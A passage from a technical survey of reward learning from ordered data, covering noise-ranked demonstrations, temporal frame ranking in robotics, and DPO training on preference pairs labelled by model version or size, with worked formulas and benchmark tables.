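A ranking by noise records which run had more noise, but not how much more. Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2020), in *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression*, object that this distorts the reward. They consider three runs at different noise levels and hold the predicted returns of the best and worst fixed. The Bradley-Terry loss is then lowest when the middle run's predicted return is halfway between the other two. That may be roughly right for noise levels of 0%, 50% and 100%, but the loss is still lowest at the midpoint when the levels are 0%, 1% and 100%, even though the middle run is then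 nearly as good as the best one.

The proof treats each run's return as a number that training can set freely. A real reward network is more constrained because it sums rewards over individual states, and a run with 1% noise passes through nearly the same states as a run with none, so the distortion is probably milder in practice. The argument also applies to ranking by date, which likewise discards how much a learner improved between two checkpoints.

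To find out how noise really affects performance, the team added it to well-trained policies in five Atari games and five robot tasks. Returns typically stayed high at first, dropped, and then levelled off. A *sigmoid*, an S-shaped curve with four adjustable parameters, described this well:

$$\sigma(\eta) = \frac{c}{1 + e^{-k(\eta - x_0)}} + y_0$$

Here $\eta$ is the noise level, $x_0$ is the centre of the drop, $k$ sets its steepness, $c$ is its height and $y_0$ is the vertical offset. With $c = 1{,}000$, $k = -20$, $x_0 = 0.3$ and $y_0 = 0$, a policy earns about 998 without noise, 997 with 1% noise and 18 with 50% noise. The midpoint rule would give the middle run about 499 in both cases. Across all tasks and policies, the sigmoid explained 99.6% of the variation in returns on average, compared with 81.2% for the relationship that D-REX implies.

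*Self-supervised reward regression* replaces the ranking with a curve that relates reward to noise level. It first learns a policy and a rough reward from the demonstrations, using adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), a relative of GAIL. It then adds different amounts of noise to the policy, scores the resulting runs with the rough reward, and fits a sigmoid to the scores as a function of noise level. Finally, it trains a new reward network so that the rewards along each run add up to the curve's value at that run's noise level. The curve smooths out errors in the rough reward, but it can't correct a rough reward that declines with noise for the wrong reason.

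AIRL's reward is mainly reliable for behaviour close to its own policy, so the team also developed Noisy-AIRL, which exposes the reward to noisy behaviour during training. The table shows the correlation between the learned and true rewards, averaged over five trials.

| Task | D-REX, cloned data | D-REX, Noisy-AIRL data | Curve fit, cloned data | Curve fit, Noisy-AIRL data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
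| HalfCheetah | 0.845 | 0.860 | 0.883 | 0.941 |
| Hopper | −0.023 | 0.880 | −0.050 | 0.940 |
| Ant | 0.621 | 0.199 | 0.649 | 0.970 |

On D-REX's own cloned data, the curve made almost no difference. On Hopper, nearly all of the improvement came from better data, which D-REX could use almost as well. The curve made a large difference only on Ant, and only with the better data. So the midpoint objection is mathematically correct but explains only part of what went wrong with D-REX. The paper's introduction makes D-REX look better than this, because the 0.797 it quotes for Hopper comes from ordinary AIRL data.

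Policies trained on the new rewards did much better than D-REX's. On HalfCheetah they earned 2,853, compared with 1,619 for D-REX's policy and 1,085 for the demonstration. They earned 3,298 on Hopper, compared with 1,574 for D-REX, and 3,944 on Ant, compared with 2,185. For each method, though, the team used the true reward to pick the best of five learned rewards.

The team also taught a real robot arm a table tennis topspin stroke from five mediocre demonstrations. Random motor commands don't suit a physical arm, so they added between zero and eight smooth disturbances to the speed of each joint. The ball came back 32% faster than in the demonstrations. The abstract also reports 40% more topspin, but the team's measure of spin, the ball's downward acceleration, rose by only 14%. That measure includes gravity, so the spin itself may have risen by more. These averages cover only successful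 strokes. The robot succeeded in 75% of attempts, compared with 20% for AIRL.

Noise has further problems that fitting a curve does not solve. A follow-up paper, *Towards Sample-efficient Apprenticeship Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration* (Chen, Paleja and Gombolay, 2021), points out that the damage depends on where the noise falls. One random action at the top of a staircase can do more harm than fifty on a flat floor, so two runs with equal noise may perform very differently. The paper also notes that random noise produces a limited variety of bad behaviour. Its replacement for noise degrades the policy more systematically and recovers the true reward at least as well as a leading earlier method. *Imitating the Imperfect* adds that in more complex tasks, performance may not decline steadily as noise increases.

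### Using the order of moments within one attempt

The other substitute uses successful attempts alone. When a competent person opens a door, the door is more open at the end of the video than at the start, so one can label later frames as better than earlier ones. The label again comes from the order in time, but the actor has to succeed, as with Rank2Reward, whereas date ranking does not require success.

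Ranking Alice's games by date correctly places her lost games below the ones she won later. But ranking the positions within a lost game by their order rates the final one highest, even though she has been beaten by then. Frame order is also useless for a robot that runs at a steady speed, because frame 900 is no better than frame 100. Ranking the robot's runs by date can still show that faster runs are better.

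*Learning rewards for robotic ultrasound scanning using probabilistic temporal ranking* (Burke, Lu and colleagues, 2020) uses frame order on a task in which even experts spend much of their time searching. The robot presses an ultrasound probe against a soft container of gel to find a tumour-like lump, a piece of Blu Tack. Maximum-entropy methods do badly on this task because they reward what appears often, and much of a scan shows nothing of interest.

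The method draws two images from the same scan and labels the later one as better. It applies the logistic formula of the Bradley-Terry model to the difference between the two images' rewards. A few labels that contradict the rest raise the loss only slightly, so the reward may dip during a scan. Images that look alike must also have similar rewards. If an air pocket appears early in one scan and late in another, it gets an intermediate reward, while the lump, which tends to appear late in every scan, gets a high one.

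The team first tested temporal ranking in a simple grid world with a hidden target, using five demonstrations in each of 100 layouts. When the demonstrators walked straight to the target, its policies earned 9.51 on average, about the same as the 9.58 of a maximum-entropy method. When the demonstrators had to explore to find the target, temporal ranking fell to 7.42 and maximum entropy to 3.31. A third method, which assumed that reward rises linearly over the demonstration, earned 7.39 with the direct demonstrations and 2.77 with the exploratory ones.

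Temporal ranking can still work when demonstrations include exploration, if the exploration differs from one demonstration to the next. Suppose instead that every operator scans the empty left side of the container, then the empty right side, and then finds the lump in the middle. Images of the right side always come after images of the left, so they get a higher reward, and a robot trained on that reward would move right even though both sides are empty. More scans that follow the same routine would strengthen the error.

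For the real container, the team recorded 10 scans while guiding the robot's arm by hand and drew 50,000 image pairs from them. People supplied 5,000 comparisons, but only to test the result. Temporal ranking agreed better with the human ratings than the alternatives did. In 15 trials with each reward, the robot's final images had an average human rating of 0.254 with temporal ranking and 0.119 with maximum entropy.

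The full model also learned to compress and reconstruct the images, which kept it from relying on trivial details. In a variant without that requirement, the reward did little more than rise with time, because the network had learned to tell early images from late ones by features unrelated to the lump. Anything that changes steadily during a recording, such as a shadow or an on-screen timer, could cause the same failure.

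### From order to amount of progress

Burke and colleagues' labels record only which of two images came later. More recent methods also use the time between frames and usually learn from videos of many robot tasks.

In *PROGRESSOR*, Ayalew, Zhang and colleagues (2024) train a network on sets of three frames from expert videos: a starting frame, a goal frame and one in between. The network predicts how far the middle frame is from the start to the goal, as a fraction. If the start is frame 10, the goal frame 50 and the middle frame 30, the correct answer is 20/40, or 0.5. The prediction is a probability distribution, so it also includes a measure of uncertainty. During reinforcement learning, the reward is the predicted progress minus a penalty for uncertainty. The method assumes that an expert's progress never reverses.

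A network trained only on expert videos may give high scores to a novice's strange behaviour. Ayalew and colleagues counter this with *push-back*. As the new policy trains, they repeatedly train the network to lower its progress estimates for the policy's own runs to 90% of their current value. They also keep training it on expert videos. In effect, this adds a second ranking, with the expert above the learner.

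They tested the method on six simulated robot-arm tasks from Meta-World, without using the true reward. It surpassed the other methods' final results at opening a drawer and hammering after 10% of the 1.5 million training steps. Most of the other methods failed almost entirely at opening a door and inserting a peg. Push-back helped most with opening the door and hammering. In a simple reaching task, however, the policy succeeded early and then got worse. They suspect that push-back kept lowering the scores of behaviour that was already nearly as good as the expert's. A real robot also learned from a version of the method trained on kitchen videos, even when half of the robot's own demonstrations were failures. *ProgAgent* (2026) uses the same three-frame signal, with a similar push-back, for agents that learn a series of tasks.

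*TimeRewarder* (Liu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) drops the goal frame and allows negative progress. Its network takes two frames from an expert video and predicts the time between them as a share of the video's length. In a video of 101 frames, going from frame 20 to frame 50 counts as 0.3, and going from 50 to 20 counts as −0.3. Playing a success backwards is an easy way to produce examples of things going wrong. Training uses neighbouring frames more often than distant ones, since the reward for each step of the new policy is the predicted time between one frame and the next. When the team removed the backward pairs, performance dropped sharply in pushing with a stick and in basketball, where the network began to score failed grasps as partial success.

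On nine of ten Meta-World tasks, with 100 expert videos for each task, this reward gave the highest success rate and the fastest learning. It also beat Meta-World's hand-written reward on nine, apparently because that reward gives little guidance before the robot touches the object. But the policies also received a separate signal whenever they completed the task. Without it, no policy succeeded within the 200,000 steps allowed, though some completed part of a task. The order of frames can speed up learning when a separate signal confirms success, but it did not replace that signal in these tests. Ayalew and colleagues' policies did learn without one, but they had more than seven times as many steps.

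### Tasks that go backwards before they go forwards

Liu and colleagues describe a case in which frame order gives the wrong answer even for a perfect expert. A robot reaches towards a drawer, opens it, puts an object inside and withdraws its hand. The frame in which the hand approaches looks the same as the frame in which it withdraws. In their six-frame version, the approach frame is four steps from the goal and the withdrawal frame is one step away. A network that takes single frames as input can't distinguish the two, so it learns the average, 2.5 steps.

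| Frame | True steps to goal | Learned steps to goal | Change on reaching this frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 5 | 5 | |
| Hand near drawer, going in | 4 | 2.5 | +2.5 |
| Second stage | 3 | 3 | −0.5 |
| Third stage | 2 | 2 | +1 |
| Hand near drawer, coming out | 1 | 2.5 | −0.5 |
| Finished | 0 | 0 | +2.5 |

If the reward for each step is the reduction in learned distance, the robot gets a large reward for moving its hand to the drawer and then a penalty for each of two correct steps. A policy that gives most weight to immediate reward may well stop at the drawer. Liu and colleagues suggest showing the network several recent frames instead of one, which would distinguish the two moments, but they list frequent back-and-forth motion as a current limitation.

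*Rank-Then-Act* (Maksyuta, Bredis and colleagues, 2026) avoids placing a whole episode on a single scale. A vision-language model, which accepts both images and text, sees the first frame of an expert clip followed by the rest in shuffled order. It assigns each shuffled frame a place in time, and training rewards it for getting the order right. If the frames were shown in their true order, the model could score perfectly by numbering them 1, 2, 3 without looking at them.

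The team then freezes this scorer and trains a policy. Every 15 steps, it shuffles the policy's frames from those steps, and the scorer puts them in order. The reward is the *Spearman rank correlation* between the scorer's order and the real one, which runs from −1 for a complete reversal to 1 for a perfect match. With four frames and the last two swapped, it would be 0.8. The policy therefore earns reward when the scorer rates its recent behaviour as progressing the way experts do.

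Most of the tests used Catrap, a puzzle game for the Game Boy. Levels 4 and 6 contain dead ends, so the player has to backtrack. The table gives the success rate and its standard deviation across training runs. The last two rows are for scorers that were not trained on the game.

| Reward | Level 2 | Level 4 | Level 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True success signal | 0.50 ± 0.22 | 0.07 ± 0.09 | 0.20 ± 0.00 |
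| Scorer without training | 0.47 ± 0.25 | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 0.04 ± 0.08 |
| Rank2Reward | 0.60 ± 0.28 | 0.20 ± 0.00 | 0.13 ± 0.09 |
| Rank-Then-Act | 1.00 ± 0.00 | 0.72 ± 0.35 | 0.32 ± 0.27 |
| Rank-Then-Act, robot-arm videos | 1.00 ± 0.00 | 0.87 ± 0.19 | 0.53 ± 0.19 |
| Rank-Then-Act, sofa-assembly videos | 1.00 ± 0.00 | 0.07 ± 0.09 | 0.20 ± 0.28 |

The success rate falls on the levels that need backtracking, but these levels are harder for every method, including the one trained on the true success signal, so the drop can't be attributed to backtracking alone. Oddly, a scorer trained on robot-arm videos did at least as well as the main version on every level. Each of these results comes from three to five training runs, so the difference may be chance. It may also mean that the reward depends partly on general signs of the direction of time, and less on an understanding of the puzzle. On the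 longer game Kirby, Rank-Then-Act succeeded in only 7% of attempts, compared with 40% for the method trained on the true success signal.

In Meta-World, Rank-Then-Act beat Rank2Reward when both used only their ranking reward, but methods that added a GAIL-style classifier did better. Maksyuta and colleagues think the scorer sometimes gave high scores to runs in which the robot moved plausibly but failed the task.

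They also built trajectories that go forwards and then back over the same ground, to test whether the reward would reflect the lack of progress. With very short windows, the total reward kept rising as the trajectory went back and forth. Medium windows largely corrected this, but long ones averaged out almost all of the signal. The right length presumably depends on how long a task's detours are, which an observer with only the videos would have to guess.

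## Preference pairs from earlier and later versions of a language model

Two versions of a language model are easier to compare than two robots at different stages of training, because both versions can answer the same prompt. An engineer can give a prompt to an old checkpoint and the current model, label the current model's response as better (the *chosen* response) and the old one's as worse (the *rejected* response), and train on the pair with DPO. Nobody has to read either response, because the labels depend only on which version produced each response.

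Some published variants of this recipe take the chosen response from a dataset or a larger model, and others keep a judge that can override the ranking implied by version order.

### Rejecting the model's latest answers

*Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024) introduced SPIN (self-play fine-tuning). SPIN starts from a model trained to imitate a dataset of example answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning. The model writes its own answer to each prompt in that dataset. The dataset's answer becomes the chosen response, and the model's becomes the rejected one. Training then uses a loss of the same form as DPO's, with the current model as the reference policy. In the next round, the newly trained model writes the answers to reject. Like push-back in Ayalew and colleagues' robot experiments, SPIN ranks a fixed expert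 above a learner that keeps improving.

The starting model was zephyr-7b-sft-full, a version of Mistral-7B that Hugging Face had fine-tuned on UltraChat200k, a dataset of 200,000 dialogues. SPIN used 50,000 of the dataset's prompts. The table gives the average over six benchmarks and the scores on three of them: GSM8K (school mathematics), TruthfulQA (questions that invite common falsehoods) and MMLU (exam questions).

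| Training | Average | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 58.14 | 26.76 | 43.73 | 60.92 |
| One more pass of imitation | 57.23 | 25.85 | 44.39 | 57.89 |
| SPIN, round 1 | 60.80 | 35.10 | 49.18 | 60.03 |
| SPIN, round 2 | 62.12 | 35.78 | 55.17 | 59.34 |
| SPIN, round 3 | 62.97 | 38.06 | 54.91 | 59.93 |
| SPIN, round 4 | 63.16 | 38.97 | 54.90 | 59.99 |
| DPO on 62,000 pairs judged by GPT-4 | 61.31 | 33.43 | 55.19 | 58.52 |

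The dataset's answers still helped as the better half of a pair after training the model to imitate them had stopped helping. From the second round, SPIN also did better on average than DPO trained with GPT-4's judgments. The team takes the shrinking gains as a sign that the model was reaching its limit. But it also cut the learning rate to a fifth from round 3 and raised the penalty coefficient from 0.1 to 5 in round 4, and both changes would shrink the gains anyway.

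SPIN needs no preference labels, but it does need answers better than the model's own. The paper calls these answers human, but it also states that the UltraChat dialogues came from OpenAI's Turbo APIs, so the answers in this experiment were written by another company's language model.

### The reward implied by version labels

Suppose a later policy $p$ and an earlier policy $q$ each write one response to the same prompt, independently, and the label always favours the response from $p$. An observer sees the two responses, $a$ and $b$, in random order. Either $a$ came from $p$ and $b$ from $q$, which has probability $p(a)q(b)$, or the reverse, which has probability $p(b)q(a)$. By Bayes' rule, the probability that $a$ is the chosen one is

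$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{p(a)\,q(b)}{p(a)\,q(b) + p(b)\,q(a)} = \sigma\left(\ln\frac{p(a)}{q(a)} - \ln\frac{p(b)}{q(b)}\right)$$

The Bradley-Terry model sets this same probability to $\sigma(r(a) - r(b))$. With enough data and no restriction on the reward function, the cross-entropy loss is lowest when the two expressions agree for every pair, so

$$r(x, y) = \ln\frac{p(y \mid x)}{q(y \mid x)} + c(x)$$

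where $c(x)$ can be any function of the prompt. Chen and colleagues prove the same result for SPIN's pairs, with the dataset in the role of $p$.

The learned reward is therefore a log-ratio that measures how much more often the later version gives a response than the earlier one, whatever the reason. Suppose 20% of the earlier version's responses contain a bulleted list, compared with 60% of the later version's, and the reward can depend only on whether there is a list. A response with a list gets a reward of $\ln(0.6/0.2) = 1.10$, and one without gets $\ln(0.4/0.8) = -0.69$. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this difference of about 1.8 means that a response with a list is predicted to beat one without it 86% of the time. Readers might be indifferent to lists, in which case human labels would give a difference of zero.

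The log-ratio can still be the right reward if the late version is the exact solution to the penalised problem, as with DPO's implied reward. Lists would then get a reward of 1.8 units because training rewarded them. But they would get the same reward, and the pairs would look identical, if lists had become more common only because a batch of fine-tuning data happened to contain many of them. Fitting a reward to the pairs also adds nothing for someone who has both models and can compute the log-ratio directly, as the "progress advantage" method does to score an agent's steps.

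The result also depends on how strongly one trains on this reward. When training starts from the early version, the best policy under a penalty with coefficient $\beta$ is proportional to $q \times (p/q)^{1/\beta}$. The table applies this formula to the list example.

| Penalty coefficient $\beta$ | Responses with a list |
|---|---|
| 5 | 26% |
| 1 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 90% |
| 0.1 | over 99.99% |

With a coefficient of 1, the result is $p$, the later checkpoint that the engineer already had. A smaller coefficient goes beyond $p$, which is the only way the pairs can produce something better than the later version. But it extrapolates everything that changed between the two versions, including the use of lists. Real training runs stop long before they reach these end points. Otherwise, a coefficient of 0.1, which is a common choice and the one SPIN used in its first three rounds, would extrapolate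 these changes too far.

SPIN has some protection against this, because once the model uses more lists than the dataset does, its rejected responses contain more lists than the chosen ones and the next round penalises lists. Chen and colleagues prove that the process stops only when the model's answers have the same distribution as the dataset's, but this doesn't guarantee that it reaches that point. In the list example with a coefficient of 0.1, each fully trained round would overshoot the target by nine times the previous error, measured in log-odds, so SPIN probably depends on short training runs. Pairs from two frozen checkpoints lack this correction and keep favouring lists however many the trained model already writes.

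### A larger model over a smaller one

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this kind of extrapolation with bold section headings. Before training, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote an average of 5.9 headed sections per response. After DPO training to prefer responses with three sections to responses with two, it wrote 81.1, turning nearly every word into a heading. Training it to imitate the three-section responses instead reduced the average to 4.4. DPO with the preference reversed reduced it to 1.1, and DPO on pairs in which both responses had three sections left it almost unchanged at 6.1.

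The team presents this as evidence for its hypothesis that a model can learn from the difference between two responses even if both are worse than the model's own. The result supports this hypothesis, but it also shows the danger of training on a difference alone. The chosen responses never have two sections and the rejected ones never have three, so the log-ratio has no finite value, and the labels don't indicate how many sections are enough.

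In the test closest to comparing two versions of one model, Geng and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to prefer its own responses to those of the smaller Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Its average over eight benchmarks rose from 63.9 to 64.3. The average fell to 63.2 when they reversed the labels, and to 62.7 when they trained the model only to imitate its own responses. The direction of the labels evidently mattered, but a gain of 0.4 points is small.

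The gains were much larger when both responses came from other models. The team took the prompts from Tülu 3, an openly documented training recipe whose preference data relies on models of up to 72 billion parameters and on GPT-4o as the judge. They replaced the recipe's preference pairs with pairs of responses from two small models of the same family, always labelling the larger model's response as better. They then used these pairs to train Tülu-3-8B-SFT, which had been through supervised fine-tuning but not preference training.

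| Preference data | Average of 11 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 63.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B and 1.5B, with GPT-4o's labels | 62.9 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | 63.0 |

Training on responses from the best pair of models matched training on the original data, although the larger model in the pair averages only 57.5 on these benchmarks. GPT-4o's annotations for the original data cost about $10,000. Even using the 1.5B model's responses as the chosen half helped, though that model scores 11.4 points below the one being trained. The recipe also raised OLMo-2-7B-SFT's average from 50.0 to 55.0, compared with 54.8 for that model's original preference data.

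The method uses no judge to label these pairs, but it relies on prior knowledge that larger models in a family are better. When GPT-4o relabelled the best data set, it disagreed with 19.5% of the size-based labels, but using its labels instead brought no improvement on average. This is more disagreement than T-REX tolerated on Hopper, though errors can cancel out much more in a data set of this size.

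Training on pairs in which the chosen response is better does not always improve the model. The team tried all 21 pairs of Qwen 2.5 models, from 0.5B to 72B, and had GPT-4o rate samples of their responses from 1 to 5. Results improved as the average gap in ratings widened to about 0.55 points, then levelled off. Pairing the 72B model with the 32B or 14B model left the trained model worse than it started. The team suspects that DPO was lowering the probability of both responses, which does harm when both are much better than what the model can write itself. The gains from a wider gap are another reason to space checkpoints widely, since neighbouring ones probably differ by less than 0.55 points.

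Geng and colleagues also prove a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression, where each model is just a list of weights. Let $\alpha_0$, $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ be the cosines of the angles between the correct weights and those of the student, the better teacher and the worse teacher. Training the student to prefer the better teacher's answers moves its weights along the difference between the two teachers. Given enough dimensions, this improves the student if

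$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2) > \alpha_0 N$$

where $N$ measures how far the difference between the teachers' errors points in the same direction as the student's own errors. For a student with 80% accuracy and teachers with 70% and 60%, the cosines are 0.81, 0.59 and 0.31, so $N$ has to stay below about 0.12. If one draws the teachers at random among all those with these accuracies, at least 90% of pairs satisfy the condition once there are more than 2,000 dimensions.

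Unlike randomly drawn models, two checkpoints of one training run share most of their errors. Subtracting one checkpoint's weights from the other's cancels these errors, but not a habit that only the later checkpoint has. If the student has the same habit, $N$ is large, and training makes the habit worse.

Developers of released models have nevertheless adopted the method. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, reports that further training the reasoning model to imitate reasoning written by Qwen3 32B made it worse, but pairing the same text with much weaker responses gave a useful training signal. In Interconnects' newsletter post *Olmo 3*, the developers identify the weaker model as Qwen3 0.6B, describe Hugging Face's method for SmolLM3 as very similar, and report stronger gains than they had expected.

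*Decomposing the Delta* (2026) examines why such pairs help with reasoning. It distinguishes the difference in capability between the two models from the difference in quality between two particular responses. When a more capable model produced the chosen responses, they differed more from the rejected ones on all five aspects of reasoning that the paper measured, and the paper attributes gains outside the training domain to this larger difference. That is encouraging for pairs of models of very different sizes, but two checkpoints of one model may differ much less on all five aspects.

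### Habits that give the version away

Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, got much worse results from pairs labelled by model size. They argue that a fixed pair of models differs in style as well as quality, and that DPO can learn to tell the two apart by style alone. Suppose a feature appears in a share $p_c$ of the chosen model's responses and a share $p_r$ of the rejected model's. A classifier that sees only this feature, and guesses when both responses have it or both lack it, identifies the chosen response with accuracy

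$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|$$

For lists in 60% and 20% of responses, this gives 70%. More data from the same two models does not lower the figure.

The overall shares can also hide the problem. Suppose half the prompts are mathematical. The chosen model uses lists in 90% of its answers to these and in 10% of its other answers, while the rejected model uses them in 50% of its answers to both kinds of prompt. Overall, each model uses lists half the time, so the formula gives 50%, no better than chance. But within each kind of prompt the gap is 40 points, so a model that takes the prompt into account can pick the chosen response 70% of the time.

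To test the effect on training, Curci and colleagues started from a preference data set of many models' responses, judged by a language model. They kept the prompts and replaced the responses with pairs from two models in the same family. The original data raised OLMo2-1B-SFT's average on four benchmarks by 4.80 points, from 38.75. The replacement data lowered it by an average of 0.14 points across the model pairs they tried. They also trained six other models on response pairs from Qwen3 4B and 0.6B. Three got worse, and the other three either stayed about the same or gained much less than from the original data.

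During training, models given the single-pair data learned to separate chosen from rejected responses more accurately than models given the original data, but they scored lower on the benchmarks. This is consistent with their having learned to recognise the larger model's style. The single-pair data lacks both the variety of models and the judge, so this comparison does not separate their effects. But when the team added more models without bringing back the judge, most of the trained models recovered some of the lost benchmark performance, so variety seems to matter on its own.

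These findings are hard to reconcile with Geng and colleagues' success on two different models. The size of the trained model doesn't explain the difference, since Curci and colleagues included several with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The two studies used mostly different prompts, pairs and trained models, and any of these could be responsible. Curci and colleagues also note that the Olmo 3 developers found size-based labels and a judge's labels complementary. For now, it seems unwise to assume that a single pair of models can replace a judge on a new task.

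Two checkpoints of one model are also a fixed pair, so the accuracy formula applies to them. But adding more checkpoints helps less than adding more models. In a varied pool, a model that uses many lists is sometimes the better of the two and sometimes the worse, so the effect of lists partly averages out. If lists become steadily more common during a single training run, the later version has more of them in every pairing. Suppose the share of responses with lists rises evenly from 20% to 60% over five checkpoints. The average gap over all ten pairings is 20 points, which still lets the classifier pick the later response 60% of the time. This is lower than the 70% for the first and last checkpoints alone only because many of the pairs are closer together, which also reduces their difference in quality.

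Length, tone, formatting and willingness to refuse could all drift in this way during training. One remedy is to pair responses that match on the feature, such as a list with a list. Geng and colleagues' control, in which both responses had three sections, suggests that this works, since the number of sections barely changed, but it requires someone to identify the feature first.

### Letting a judge overrule the order

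Another remedy is to have different versions of the model write the responses and a judge rank them. *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) does this with a model that judges its own work. It builds on *self-rewarding*, in which a model writes several responses to each prompt, scores them, and trains with DPO on the best and worst. Over four rounds of self-rewarding, the quality gap between chosen and rejected responses, as rated by GPT-4o-mini, shrank to a ninth of its original size. The paper proves that DPO's updates vanish as the model's internal representations of the two responses converge.

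Their method keeps the responses apart by using other versions of the model. In each round, it goes through these steps:

1. The current model and the original model each write seven responses to a prompt, and the current model scores all 14 out of 5.
2. The current model's best response becomes the chosen one. The original model's worst response becomes the rejected one, unless the current model's own worst scores as low or lower.
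3. DPO on these pairs produces a temporary "future" model, which writes seven more responses.
4. If the current model scores the best of these above the existing chosen response, it replaces that response.
5. The current model trains on the revised pairs and becomes the model for the next round.

The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B after the last round. AlpacaEval 2.0 measures how often GPT-4o prefers the model's responses to those of a GPT-4 model. Its length-controlled version corrects for a preference for longer responses. Arena-Hard makes a similar comparison on harder prompts.

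| Method | Rounds | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0 | 5.96 | 8.73 | 6.3 |
| SPIN | 4 | 6.83 | 8.93 | 4.7 |
| Self-rewarding | 4 | 19.69 | 19.92 | 8.8 |
| With past responses only | 4 | 29.06 | 25.73 | 13.4 |
| With past and future responses | 2 | 29.44 | 27.94 | 14.6 |

The two-round version uses about as much compute as four rounds of self-rewarding, since it trains an extra model each round. Most of the improvement comes from the old rejected responses, and the future model adds little. The age of those responses may not fully explain the improvement, because the method with past responses can pick the worst of 14 candidates, and a larger pool alone would tend to produce a worse rejected response. Drawing all 14 from the current model would separate the effect of age from that of pool size.

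Responses on AlpacaEval also grew longer, from 1,324 characters for the starting model to 1,882 with self-rewarding and 2,063 with the full method. Correcting for length reduces the full method's lead over self-rewarding from 9.8 points to 8.0. The lead was larger for Qwen2.5-7B, at 17.8 points before the correction, but less than one point for Llama 3.1 70B. SPIN did poorly here despite its success on Zephyr. Its chosen answers came from a different dataset this time, and SPIN can't make a model better than the answers it imitates.

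This method labels responses by the current model's scores, not by the order of the versions. An old response becomes the rejected one only if the current model gives it a low score, and the method discards any pair in which the chosen response does not score higher. The current model had learned to judge from 1,871 examples on which GPT-4o's ranking agreed with existing ratings. Wang and colleagues call those ratings human, but they come from UltraFeedback, which Chen and colleagues describe as evaluated by GPT-4. Using a separate 13B judge instead of the model itself considerably improved the results of both this method and ordinary self-rewarding, so using several versions evidently does not make up for a weak judge.

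The more common way of building pairs automatically does not compare versions of the model. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, describe the standard procedure, which is to sample about five responses from a single model, score them with a reward model, and train with DPO on the highest- and lowest-scoring responses. All the responses come from the same policy, so a log-ratio between versions would be zero for each of them, and the ranking comes entirely from the reward model. Suppose 40% of the samples contain lists. If lists don't affect the scores, they will be about equally common among chosen and rejected responses, and training will not change how often the model uses them. But if the reward model gives higher scores to responses with lists, training will favour lists, even if their share had never changed before.

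Xiao and colleagues found that when they paired the highest-scoring response with the lowest, drawing up to 200 samples instead of five did not reliably help and sometimes hurt. Rejecting a response about two standard deviations below the average score worked better. Pairing it with a chosen response two standard deviations above the average gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct a length-controlled win rate of 48.18% on AlpacaEval 2, about three points more than the usual method. The win rate was 34.63% when the chosen response was only one standard deviation better than the rejected one.

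None of the 84 models they trained on different pairings did worse than its starting point, whereas several trained on size-based labels did. But they measured this mainly with AlpacaEval, where another language model picks the winner. The reward model and that judge may well favor the same style, so the test could miss some of the harm that Curci and colleagues found on mathematics and factual questions.

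## Recovering a reward from successive policy updates

Ranking Alice's games by date uses only their order. To infer a reward from the changes in her play, Bob has to assume something about how she updates her policy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if an observer knows only that a learner's average shortfall approaches zero over time, the observer can learn at most the optimal action, not the rest of the reward.

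### Soft policy improvement

Jacq and colleagues use *entropy-regularised* reinforcement learning, in which the learner also earns a bonus for keeping its choices varied. The bonus in each state is the entropy of the policy (a measure of how random the choice is) multiplied by a temperature $\alpha$. They do not use the simplest update rule, a greedy one that switches to the action with the highest expected return in every state, because real learners keep trying other actions.

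The *soft Q-function* $Q^{\pi_1}(s,a)$ is the expected discounted total of rewards and later bonuses if the learner takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows its current policy $\pi_1$. A *soft policy improvement* replaces $\pi_1$ with

$$\pi_2(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{Q^{\pi_1}(s,a)/\alpha}}{Z(s)}$$

where $Z(s)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. At a temperature of 1, an action whose value is higher by 1 becomes 2.7 times as likely as the alternative. At a temperature of 0.3, it becomes 28 times as likely. Soft Actor-Critic, a popular algorithm for robot control, builds on this rule.

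If a learner follows the rule exactly, its old policy affects the new one only through $Q^{\pi_1}$, which depends on how the learner expects to act later. How often it used to take an action in a given state has no direct effect on how often it takes that action there now.

### Inverting a single update

Suppose the observer knows two consecutive policies exactly, along with the temperature, the discount factor and the dynamics of the environment, meaning the probability of each next state after each action. Jacq and colleagues prove that the following reward explains the update:

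$$\bar r(s,a) = \alpha \ln \pi_2(a \mid s) + \alpha\gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_1(\cdot \mid s') \,\|\, \pi_2(\cdot \mid s')\big)\big]$$

The second term is an average over next states $s'$. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of $\ln(\pi_1/\pi_2)$ over actions drawn from $\pi_1$. It is zero where the two policies agree and grows as they diverge. The recovered reward $\bar r$ differs from the true one only by reward shaping, so both rewards have the same optimal policy.

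The proof starts by taking the logarithm of the update rule and multiplying by $\alpha$, which gives

$$\alpha \ln \pi_2(a \mid s) = Q^{\pi_1}(s,a) - \alpha \ln Z(s)$$

The left side is therefore the learner's Q-function plus a term that depends only on the state. Adding such a term has the same effect as shaping the reward, so $\alpha \ln \pi_2$ is a Q-function for some shaped reward $\bar r$. Every soft Q-function equals the immediate reward plus $\gamma$ times the expected value of the next state. Here, the value of the next state is the average of $\alpha \ln \pi_2 - \alpha \ln \pi_1$ over the actions of $\pi_1$, which is $-\alpha$ times the divergence. Subtracting $\gamma$ times the expectation of this value from $\alpha \ln \pi_2$ gives the formula for $\bar r$.

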